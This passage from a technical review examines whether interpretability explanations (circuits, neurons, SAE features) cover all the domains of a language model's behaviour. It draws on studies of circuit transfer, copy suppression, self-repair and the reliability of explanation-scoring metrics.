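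A large shortfall still doesn't prove that a component has two jobs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets, then simplified the queries and keys that determine where the second layer's head attends. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. It often disagreed on unfamiliar ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. Another simplified model, whose head attended to a single position, matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. The researchers also found gaps when they simplified models trained on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. In the bracket models, the head may well have been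 doing the same job on all inputs, with the simplification discarding details that mattered only on new ones.

### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Rai and colleagues began with two tasks, addition and entity binding, for which they already had reason to expect two mechanisms. In entity binding, the model reads a list of objects and their boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and then has to complete a sentence about what box D contains. They found a circuit for each task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then a third on a dataset that mixed the two tasks equally. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges.

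| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows make it very unlikely that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks, although someone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that it does. The mixed circuit's edges are further evidence against a single mechanism: 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. A shared mechanism that the separate searches missed would probably have added more new edges. Across the other task pairs, models and search methods, 88–99% of a mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of the single-task circuits.

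Since the circuits are the same size, the percentages also imply that the mixed circuit kept only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scored just as well on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore dispensable, or at least replaceable, which is a reason to be careful about reading much into a list of edges.

A search can miss a rarer mechanism because it averages effects across prompts. Suppose, in an invented dataset of 100 prompts, that five use a different mechanism from the rest. An edge with an effect of 1 on those five and 0 elsewhere has an average effect of 0.05. It ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.1 on every prompt, so the search may drop it. If the resulting circuit scores 0.95 on the 95 common prompts and 0 on the other five, its average is still about 0.90, well above the usual threshold.

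### Variants of the same task

Most researchers would not build a dataset that mixes addition and boxes, so Rai and colleagues also made 32 variants of four familiar tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names. The tasks were addition, boxes, continuing a repeated sequence, and choosing which person a sentence should name last, which is the task that the much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small performs. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on comparable variants, in up to three models per task. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

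| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the person | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The most striking failure came when the question asked about a different box. In Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list of eight scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the two positions got further apart. A person would call these the same task, but an auditor who always asked about the first object would have seen an excellent score and had no warning of the failure.

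Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs in the bottom row, and nearly all of those compare list positions or list lengths, so the row doesn't give a rate for language models in general. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. The repeated sequences transferred every time, so changing the surface of a task doesn't always change the mechanism.

### When the wording changes the circuit

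Wu and colleagues studied the effect of wording by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, written in several templates. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M (Pythia is a family of open models built for research) on three tasks, and in every case the circuits depended on the template. The division was clearest in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

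*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from Franco and colleagues, who used a different method that traces the flow of information through a model without ablating anything. For the task of choosing the right person, circuits for single prompts grouped into recurring "prompt families" in three models. Some heads kept their general role across templates but carried different signals. An auditor who compared only lists of heads would miss this change.

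Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can try every template, but this goes further than the evidence. If thousands of templates fall into a few families, an auditor might need only a few circuits, and the two groups in GPT-2 small are at least compatible with that. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to predict which family a new template belongs to.

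They also tested sparse models as a possible fix. Other researchers had trained models in which most weights are zero and found that these models use smaller circuits. Such a model might have too few nonzero weights to form a separate circuit for each template. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but the overlap between entirely different tasks rose to a comparable extent, so the models may simply have been reusing the same components for more things.

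Nearly all of this evidence is about which edges the circuits contain. However, Wu and colleagues report one practical failure. They tried to use a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards a plural verb in another, but the model favoured the singular. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a difference in circuit edges means a difference in mechanism. They used a task that always requires the same computation. The model sees five random words followed by a sixth, then ten more words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers varied how common the words are in the training text, using four frequency bands and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They extracted 75 circuits, using three fresh datasets per condition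 and five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The circuits looked specialised. In all five models, circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands, although the difference was small. In the largest model, the overlap (shared edges divided by all distinct edges) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also consistently bigger.

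To test whether the differences affected accuracy, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. If these extra edges were specialised, they would help mainly on their own band. In the largest model they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges added 1 point. Only 1–2% of the edges specific to one band appeared in all three extractions for that band. A circuit of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the remaining accuracy in every model but the smallest.

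They then tested the model's internal state directly, without using the circuits. They ran the model on a prompt with words from one band and replaced its residual stream at the final position with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The rate was practically the same when both prompts came from the same band.

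Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. They attribute it to the fact that a model often has several routes that would each be enough, and the search has to keep some and discard others. Small differences between datasets can change which routes the search keeps without changing what the model computes.

A method that never detects a division of labour would produce the same result, so they built a case where they knew one existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt indicated which rule applied. One rule required the model to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. The other required it to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised rule,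 and ablating the later MLPs had the opposite effect.

On those six models, the same procedure clearly separated circuits by rule. Two circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and averaged 58% accuracy on each other's prompts. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This well-designed control makes the result on word frequency much more convincing.

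The result may not hold across other domain boundaries. Copying a word is the same operation whether the word is common or rare, so one would hardly expect the mechanism to change with frequency, but it might change between legal text and Python. A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, gave similar results, with edges from one band giving the other bands 94–99% of the benefit. In one of the five models, though, circuits kept a small advantage on their own band that survived statistical correction. The control also used tiny models with two sharply separate rules, so it doesn't establish whether the procedure would detect a partial division in a real language model.

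A more important limit for coverage is that the circuits treat each head as a single unit and apply each edge at every position in the text. If a head did one thing for rare words and something else for common ones, both circuits would include it, and each would pass the other's test. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they did not test for specialisation inside components. Franco and colleagues found heads that carry different signals under different templates, which suggests that such specialisation is a real possibility.

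### Why neither overlap nor an average score is enough

Both bodies of work support the same rule, though they may seem to conflict. We cannot prove a division of labour just by finding a structural difference between circuits, or rule one out because the average score is good.

Rai and colleagues' data support the first half. Median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so overlap could not have distinguished the two groups. It was lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Their mixed circuit supports the second half, since it scored well on both tasks while combining two mechanisms.

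Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't account for the different edges that a repeated search might select, so the failed transfers might just reflect unstable searches. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from repeated searches could share as few as 21% of their edges and still match each other's accuracy to within about 2%. If that holds for entity binding, a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 is far too large for an unstable search to explain, but some of the smaller shortfalls among the 86 one-way pairs are more doubtful.

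The two studies also relied on different search methods. Rai and colleagues mainly used EAP-IG, which estimates all the edge effects at once from gradients. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC, which removes edges one by one and checks the output each time. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG at the same circuit size, its circuits got only 2–9% of prompts right in the three largest models, compared with 88–96% for ACDC. A circuit can restore the gap between two answers without making the right one the model's top choice, so this result doesn't invalidate Rai and colleagues' high faithfulness scores, but it does mean that circuits described as "faithful" can differ greatly in quality.

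The ablation method can also make a circuit look better than it is. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any one of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all conditions this way, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit may therefore pass a transfer test because of edges it doesn't include.

An auditor who finds different circuits in two domains should repeat each search, test each circuit on the other domain, and ablate only at the level of single edges. These checks still cover only the domains someone thought to compare, so some researchers search for inputs on which a circuit fails.

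### What one-way transfer can mean

Most of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in only one direction, which is the hardest outcome to interpret. One mechanism may contain the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but the circuit from two-number sums failed on three-number sums. Adding three numbers presumably uses everything that adding two does, plus something else.

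Alternatively, the two mechanisms may be distinct but share some parts. The circuit from one variant might happen to include enough of those parts to work on the other, while the second variant's circuit leaves out something essential to the first. A researcher can't distinguish this from containment using the transfer scores alone, and would have to examine what the extra edges contribute.

The word-frequency study shows that one-way transfer can also occur without a difference in mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words kept more edges and included most of the edges in the circuits for common words. On subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently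 larger, transfer was better in the opposite direction in four of the five models.

Circuit size can't fully explain the results of Rai and colleagues, who compared circuits with equal shares of the model's edges. Difficulty might still contribute. An easy variant may need only a few of those edges, so the search fills the rest of the circuit with edges that hardly matter. A harder variant would need more of the edges in its circuit.

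Testing in only one direction can mislead an auditor. An auditor who tried the circuit for three-number sums on two-number sums would see it pass, and might wrongly conclude that the circuits for the two tasks are interchangeable. It is safer to test in both directions or, if only one explanation can be developed, to develop it on the more demanding inputs.

### Grouping inputs before searching

Rai and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they record the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total estimated effect. They compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records. Then they run the usual circuit search separately on each group. This separates the prompts before any averaging, without telling the algorithm which task or variant each prompt belongs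 to.

The method separated mixtures of different tasks cleanly. One dataset for GPT-2 small combined repeated sequences with sentences about people. The method divided it into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. Circuits from the sequence groups scored highly on sequences and near zero on almost all of the sentences, and circuits from the sentence groups showed the reverse pattern. Circuits from random groups of prompts worked on both tasks, like the earlier mixed circuit.

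Within a single task, the results were more modest. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, at least 87% of prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. The resulting circuits showed a clear division for four of these pairs and a weaker one for a fifth, while random grouping showed a division for two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

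In the within-task tests, Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the number of variants, which an auditor wouldn't know. They did this because the automatic rule for choosing the number produced too many groups. They present the groups as hypotheses, which seems right. A group still needs a transfer test to show that its circuit differs in function, and someone has to work out what its prompts have in common. But the method addresses the problem that people may not think of the right domains, because it starts from what the model does with each prompt.

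### Neurons for code, maths and ordinary text

The studies so far changed the wording or difficulty of narrow tasks. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared broader domains: Python problems, mathematics and general text. For each domain, they ranked the neurons in each layer by how strongly and consistently each one pushed in the direction of its module's overall output, and took the top 1%. The overlap across all three domains was 0.085 for MLP neurons and 0.264 for the output channels of attention modules, which they also call neurons. Independent random choices would give almost no overlap, so the domains do share some important neurons, but most of the highly ranked MLP neurons differ from domain to domain.

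By the rule above, such a difference proves little without an intervention. Wang, Liu and colleagues intervened in Qwen3-4B by zeroing the top 1% of MLP neurons for Python problems, excluding those that also ranked highly on general text. Accuracy fell from 82% to 3% on the Python test they had used for the ranking, and from 84% to 1% on a second Python test. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 94% to 85%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test was unaffected. So at least for this set of neurons, the structural difference comes with a large difference in function. The effects were weaker in attention modules, perhaps because more of their neurons serve several domains.

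A smaller intervention suggests that "code" may not be a single domain. Zeroing just five MLP neurons per layer, chosen without excluding those important for general text, reduced accuracy from 82% to 74% on the first Python test and from 84% to zero on the second. Both tests consist of short Python problems, and most auditors would put them in the same category. The fall to zero might reflect a broken answer format more than lost programming ability, but either way, the result on the first test was a poor predictor of the result on the second.

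### A head that transfers and a neuron that doesn't

Transfer can also depend on the size of the component. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five models a record with a website's name and its IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), and asked for one or the other. They ablated heads one at a time and discarded those that weren't specific to this task, which left between one and nine heads per model. They then trained a simple classifier on the output of these heads to detect when the model was retrieving network information. For comparison, they trained another on a single neuron, their term for one of the numbers in a head's output.

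They applied both detectors, without retraining them, to records from a different source, mostly the names of internet providers' machines, mixed with trivia questions. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Heads, original data | Heads, new data | Neuron, original data | Neuron, new data |
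|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The neuron in Qwen3.5-9B separated the two classes perfectly on the original data, but on the new data its readings tended to indicate the wrong class. A plausible reason is that the information is spread over many of the numbers in a head's output, so one number might track the information only in the data that the researchers used to choose that number. Kadir and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly.

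The success of the heads needs some qualification, because the negative examples in the new data were trivia questions with no record in the prompt, which made them easy to tell apart from the positive ones. When the researchers asked for a website's IP address but left out the record, the detectors for both Gemma models raised a false alarm every time, so they were responding at least partly to the wording of the question. In a small trial with more natural prompts, the detectors for the five models flagged network information in all 25 cases where they should have, but also in 13 of the 25 where they should not have.

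Further interventions suggested that the heads also help retrieve two other kinds of network data, but the detectors were less reliable on both. A component can therefore keep its role in a new domain while a detector built on it works less well there, which matters for audits that rely on detectors of unsafe behaviour.

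## Scores for how much of a component's work an explanation accounts for

A transfer test compares only the domains that somebody has thought to separate. Researchers can also score an explanation over a broad corpus without first dividing the corpus into domains. Some scores measure how much of a component's effect on the output the explanation reproduces, and others measure how well the explanation predicts when the component is active.

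### Removing everything except the claimed mechanism

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) calculated a score of the first kind for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that this head makes the right answer less likely. McDougall and colleagues explain why, using the phrase "All's fair in love and" as an example. Components in earlier layers tend to predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and makes the model less likely to predict it again, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression.

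The head's weights fit the description. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, a position where the model predicts the token matches that token more strongly than any other.

To find out how much of the head's work this explains, they deleted everything else the head does:

1. They split the head's output at each position into separate contributions, one from each token the head attends to.
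2. They kept the contributions only from the 5% of those tokens that the model already considered most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with averages.
3. From each contribution they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the score of the token it came from.
4. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the untouched model's, using KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. They averaged this over OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training text.
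5. They repeated the comparison with the head's whole direct contribution to the output replaced by its average.

The share of the effect explained is then

1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head ablated).

If the average divergence were 0.0100 with the head ablated and 0.0023 with only copy suppression kept, the score would be 77%. The actual score was 76.9%. Step 2 alone gave 95.2% and step 3 alone gave 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from step 3, which restricts what the head writes.

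This score is a form of effect-weighted coverage that gives partial credit. The weight w(x) is the divergence on input x with the head ablated, and c(x) is the share of that divergence that disappears when copy suppression is restored. McDougall and colleagues also sorted the corpus into 100 groups by the size of the head's effect. The score in the top group was 88.1%, so the explanation works better where the head has a larger effect.

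This score should be compared with a baseline, because a score of 50% may be very weak evidence for an explanation. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to the other heads in the last three layers, many scored above 50%, although most of these heads don't suppress copying. A likely reason is that the procedure keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it retains.

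The score also depends heavily on how the effect is measured. It was 82% using the net change in prediction loss instead of KL divergence, but 45% using the absolute change in loss. If the reduced head makes one prediction worse and another better by the same amount, the two changes cancel in the net figure but add up in the absolute one. This matters for head 10.7, which harms almost as many predictions as it helps. A measure in which such changes cannot cancel is better for an audit.

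### What the other 23% may contain

Some of the remainder is probably copy suppression that the researchers described too narrowly. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but another was suppressed more. In nine out of ten of these cases, the other token was a close variant, such as "prison" for "prisons" or a capitalized version. Step 3 deletes the suppression of these variants because it keeps only the effect on the exact token. A broader description, in which the head suppresses a word and its variants, would recover some of this effect.

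McDougall and colleagues say they cannot precisely predict when the head acts or how strongly. Their procedure uses the real attention weights, so it doesn't require this prediction. In a stricter test, they recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, and left what the head writes unchanged. This recovered 25% of the effect, rising to 61% once they included related words and fitted two adjustable numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Of 6,000 cases, 57 still had a large error, and in 39 of these the head had attended most to a capitalised word. An explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs, and by that standard the 61% is more informative than the 76.9%.

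The remainder could also include an unrelated job. McDougall and colleagues think the head is unlikely to attend to tokens for some fundamentally different reason. But their evidence is a sample from the 5% of predictions where the head helps most, and 80% of that sample were clear cases of copy suppression. A second job that matters on other inputs might not have appeared in it.

### A domain too small to move the score

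Suppose that one domain accounts for 0.1% of a head's total effect, and that an explanation reproduces 77% of the effect everywhere else. The overall score is 77.02% if the explanation is perfect in that domain and 76.92% if it explains nothing there, a difference too small to notice. The missing 23.1% in the real study could consist of 231 completely unexplained domains of this size.

The head can still have a large effect on the inputs where such a domain occurs. If the domain makes up one token in 100,000 and the head's effect there is a hundred times its average, the domain accounts for only 0.1% of the total effect. A random sample of 6,000 tokens would have about a 6% chance of containing an example.

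Breaking the score down by size of effect, as McDougall and colleagues did, helps only a little. The top 1% of predictions can contain many kinds of text, and the explanation could fail completely on one kind while scoring 88% overall on the group, so an auditor still has to score each domain of concern separately.

### When other components compensate

Effect scores rely on ablation, so they can be misleading when later parts of a model make up for the part a researcher has removed, which is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on general training text in several families of models. They started from a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablating it lowers the token's final score by only 0.2, the rest of the model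 has repaired 0.3.

Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so the correct token's score rose after the ablation. For some heads, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the effect of ablating the head on that token. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger.

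A coverage score can be too high or too low if later components compensate for an ablation more in some domains than in others. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's score in both code and prose, which are equally common. After the head is ablated, later components restore 0.8 in code and nothing in prose, so the measured effect is 0.2 in code and 1 in prose. An explanation that is right only about prose would score 1/1.2, or 83%, and one that is right only about code would score 17%. Measured by the head's direct effect, both would score 50%. The 83% is fair if the auditor wants to know what would happen without the head, but not if the auditor wants to know what the head normally does.

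McDougall and colleagues avoided much of this problem by ablating only head 10.7's direct contribution to the output, which leaves later components unchanged. This was sensible because head 11.10 also suppresses copying, and does so more when head 10.7 is ablated. The 76.9% therefore excludes head 10.7's effects through later components, although they found that most of its effect on the loss is direct.

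Copy suppression causes some self-repair. When a model has to choose which person to name at the end of a sentence, ablating the heads that copy the right name leaves heads 10.7 and 11.10 with less to suppress. They therefore suppress less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair in that task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. They then set a neuron important to the answer to different points on a line between its values for the two statements. A dose λ of +1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is its value for the opposite statement. For most of the later units they tested, the contribution to the answer followed

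E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the neuron. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 normally, +1 at the midpoint and +4 at the opposite value. Somebody who compared only the normal run with an ablation might conclude that the unit had switched on to help, when in fact it had been opposing the neuron all along.

Of 81 units, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these opposed the neuron. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads in the circuit for choosing the right person followed the same rule, and all seven were opponents.

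The usual ablations, which replace an activation with zero or with its average, remove different amounts of signal on different prompts. They might take the activation to the midpoint on one prompt and far beyond it on another, so some of the variation in w(x) may come from the ablation rather than the component. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs involve words for truth and falsity, so their rule may not explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found on general text.

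### Precision, recall and two sanity checks

Activation-based scores compare the inputs that activate a component with the inputs that fit its explanation, without any ablation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, uses recall and precision. Recall, which the RouterInterp test also used, is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of fitting inputs that activate the component. These scores suit neurons and SAE features, which have a single activation value, better than attention heads.

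For the neuron that activates on pets, "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.67, because one of the three pictures that activate the neuron is a cat. An explanation that covers only one function of a polysemantic neuron also misses some of the inputs that activate it. "Animal" has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for the scores themselves. The missing-labels test takes the list of inputs that fit the correct explanation and deletes half of them at random. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs. A reliable score should fall both times. They ran the tests on real neurons in vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed only if it fell for more than 90% of the neurons in every test.

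| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Failed with missing labels | Precision, difference in mean activation |
| Failed with extra labels | Recall, AUC, balanced accuracy |
| Failed both | Accuracy, rank correlation |

These are the main examples among the 18 scores they tested. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both activate the component and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one.

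Most failures of these scores happen because the feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 inputs out of 100,000, and its explanation fits those 10 and 10 others. The explanation is twice as broad as it should be, yet its accuracy is 99.99% because it is right about nearly all the inputs where the feature is inactive, and its AUC is even higher. Its F1 is only 0.67, and its intersection over union is 0.5. SAE features are supposed to be active rarely, so an auditor studying them should be especially suspicious of accuracy and AUC.

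Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, because F1 and correlation are averages over a dataset. A domain that accounts for one in a thousand of a neuron's activations will hardly affect either score.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

The most common way to check a neuron's explanation is to show people the inputs that activate it most and ask whether the explanation fits. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that this measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. The check doesn't test whether the explanation fits weaker activations, or whether other inputs that fit the explanation leave the neuron inactive.

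Adding a few random inputs to the strongest ones doesn't solve the problem. In the extra-labels test in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, correlation fell on 99.9% of real neurons with ordinary samples, but on only 60% with samples of 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones. With so few random inputs, a sample seldom contains anything that would show that an explanation is too broad.

A purely random sample has the opposite weakness. If a concept appears in one image out of a thousand, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no example. The crowd-sourcing study therefore sampled more heavily from images where the neuron was strongly active and a cheap image-labelling model predicted that the concept was present. It then corrected for this by weighting, so that an image drawn at 20 times the normal rate counted for one twentieth as much. This method needed about a thirtieth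 as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. A better way of combining unreliable ratings gave a further fivefold saving, and together the two changes reduced the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

The method estimates correlation efficiently, but it could make a missed domain harder to see. It gives a fairly low sampling rate to images that strongly activate the neuron but lack the proposed concept, and those images would reveal a second function. The researchers also tried sampling by activation alone, which was less efficient than their main method but much better than random sampling. It seems the better choice for an auditor looking for domains the explanation leaves out.

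### Coverage across weak and strong activations

One way to explain a polysemantic neuron is to combine several concepts, as in "(cat AND white) OR dog". In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) find explanations like this for neurons in image models. They divide each neuron's activations into five ranges from weak to strong and search for the combination of up to three concepts that best fits each range.

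La Rosa and Gilpin score how well an explanation fits a component by comparing the activated area with the area showing the concepts the explanation names. Activation coverage, which corresponds to recall, is the share of the activated area that shows the named concepts. Detection accuracy, which corresponds to precision, is the share of the area showing those concepts that is activated. Their method lets the user choose any list of concepts, and they compare it with a method whose concepts are fixed in advance.

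| Image model | Concepts | Activation range | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Chosen by user | Weakest | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Places | Chosen by user | Strongest | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Birds | Chosen by user | Strongest | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Birds | Fixed | Strongest | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The last row shows why coverage alone is not enough. The fixed method's explanations for the bird model often used words as general as "bird" or "animal", which cover most of the strong activations but predict almost nothing about where in the picture they occur. La Rosa and Gilpin's explanations have much lower coverage but are more informative.

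Even so, on average their explanations for the model trained on places leave 79% of the strongest activated area outside the named regions. Part of this may be an artefact, because the researchers stretch a coarse grid of activations to the size of the image, and a blurred patch will never match the outline of a lamp exactly. The limit of three concepts and the list of available concepts also matter. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but neither "shop" nor "shop window" was on the list, so the search returned words for brand names. The explanation improved when the researchers added the missing concepts.

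The higher scores for weak activations aren't reassuring either. La Rosa and Gilpin note that when weak activations don't match anything in particular, the search often returns a default answer, such as "building" or "person".

### New text that ought to activate a feature

A stricter check is to write new text that fits an explanation and see whether the component responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, gives a language model the description of an SAE feature and asks for varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should strongly activate the feature. If the feature stays inactive, the description may be too broad, or it may name the right concept but the feature detects that concept unreliably.

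Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by leaving out the description. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

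Most features did well, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with high scores on a standard test of interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages don't seem to explain these results. People compared 62 of the passages that failed to activate a feature with real activating examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from examples that activate the feature, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

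One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates instead of a general one on some inputs. A feature for mathematics might stay inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active there. An explanation of the mathematics feature would then fail across the whole subdomain of algebra, even though every example the researcher looked at was about mathematics. Larger SAEs, which have more specific features, had lower average sensitivity (0.85–0.87 with a million features, compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000).

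In statistics, "sensitivity" is another word for recall, but here it corresponds to precision as Oikarinen and colleagues define it. This is because Tian and colleagues treat the concept as the truth and the feature as a detector of it, while Oikarinen and colleagues treat the feature's activity as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it.

| Source | Share of activating inputs that fit | Share of fitting inputs that activate |
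|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Recall | Precision |
| La Rosa and Gilpin | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
| Tian and colleagues | Not measured | Sensitivity |

Text generated from a description can't reveal jobs that the description leaves out, and neither can the prompts that Herbst and colleagues wrote from expert labels. Tian and colleagues avoided descriptions, but they excluded features that activated fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and features that needed more context than the study's short passages provided. These filters removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, including the rare features that might matter most to a safety audit.

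### Scoring the same feature twice

Even a suitable score may not be repeatable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested scores that language models assign automatically to explanations of SAE features. They varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the wording of the explanation, and measured how consistently each feature scored. Their measure is

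ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

If the variance in scores between features is 0.01 and the variance among repeated scores for one feature is 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when features differ no more than noise would produce.

The table shows two of the scores, simulation and detection, for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. In simulation, a language model reads the explanation and predicts the feature's activation on each token. In detection, it judges which passages activate the feature.

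| What varied | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording an explanation hardly mattered, but drawing new examples from the same corpus changed the scores almost completely. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

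Averages hide how unreliable the individual scores are. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora, so a study that reported only the mean would look stable. But an auditor needs the individual scores to know which features have bad explanations. Worst-domain coverage is especially vulnerable to noise, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be lower than the true minimum.

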